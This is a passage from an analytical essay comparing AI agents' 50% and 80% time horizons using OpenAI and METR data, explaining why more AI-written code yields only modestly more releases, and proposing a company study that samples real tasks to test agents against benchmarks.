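We can use OpenAI's four success rates to roughly estimate the growth rate. If we assume that a typical task takes 2.8 hours in the two-to-four-hour group and 5.7 hours in the four-to-eight-hour group (the geometric mean of each range's endpoints), we can fit METR's logistic curve exactly to each month's two rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
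|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

The same data seem to support both sides. OpenAI's internal horizon at 50% success grew nearly as fast as METR's, which doubles about every four months. OpenAI's horizon barely grew at 80% success, the level Naam uses. Agents became much better at long tasks, but their success rate fell less steeply as tasks got longer, so the estimate for short tasks hardly changed.

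The 80% row is much less reliable than the 50% row because it extrapolates the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Its agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is also partly luck, since he adjusted OpenAI's figures upward and we did not. But Naam, who had success rates for more task lengths, also found slow growth at 80%.

Unclear instructions could explain why the 80% horizon grows so slowly. If one request in ten is impossible to carry out as written, regardless of length, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If one in five is impossible, no agent can exceed 80%. Broken benchmark tasks have the same effect, but METR can repair or remove them.

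Whether to adjust for such requests depends on the question. Someone measuring what the model can do should leave them out, since a person would have failed too. An employer deciding how much supervision an agent needs should count them, unless a human colleague would have noticed the problem and asked. Naam's comparison is therefore better evidence that agents are still unreliable in ordinary use than that their underlying abilities have stopped following the trend.

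### More code and few more releases

An agent can also complete a task without adding much to what an organisation produces. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%.

Both figures could be true. Suppose AI lets developers write code 2.8 times as fast and leaves everything else unchanged, including the time they spend deciding what to build, reviewing code and testing it. Releases would rise by 30% if writing code had taken up about 36% of the total time. Even if AI then cut the time for writing code to zero, releases would rise by only 56% from their original level. Further gains would have to come from the other 64% of the work, much of which requires judgment.

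This is only one possible explanation. The 180% is the top of a range, so the typical gap may be smaller. Developers may be writing code that nobody needs. They may also be putting more into each release, in which case a count of releases would understate what AI had added.

According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, OpenAI reported in September that the amount of code shipped per contributor had risen several-fold from pre-2025 levels. The number of experiments per researcher had reached a record in August. OpenAI cautioned that more lines of code need not mean more research progress, and that a shortage of computing power may increasingly limit how fast it can run experiments.

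Meanwhile, the models have improved only a little faster than before. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the best public models since late 2024. Agent work has increased 11-fold since May, but the pace of progress has increased far less. The full effect may not be visible yet, because a model released in November reflects research from many months before.

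### A fair sample of real work

A company could measure the gap between tests and real work properly by drawing a random sample of its tasks before anyone decides whether to give them to a person or an agent. The sample would include tasks that nobody expects an agent to manage. The company would also save the code and documents as they stood on the day of the sample, so that older and newer models could start from the same point.

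Some of its staff would do a random subset of the sampled tasks and record how long they took. Experienced reviewers, not told who or what had done each piece of work, would then decide whether to accept it. Where possible, a program would score the same work. If the agents' work often passed the automatic scoring but reviewers rejected it, the scoring would be the problem. If the work failed both checks on tasks no longer than those agents pass in METR's suite, the messiness of real work would be a better explanation.

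The company would also have to run models released about a year apart and compare their 50% and 80% horizons on its own sample with those on METR's suite. If horizons on real work differ in length but grow at the same rate, a four-month doubling time would make the newer model's horizon about eight times as long as the older model's on both sets of tasks. If the 19-month estimate for reliable work is right, the newer model's 80% horizon on the company's tasks would be only about 1.6 times as long. That difference should be visible even with the wide margins of error usual for time horizons.
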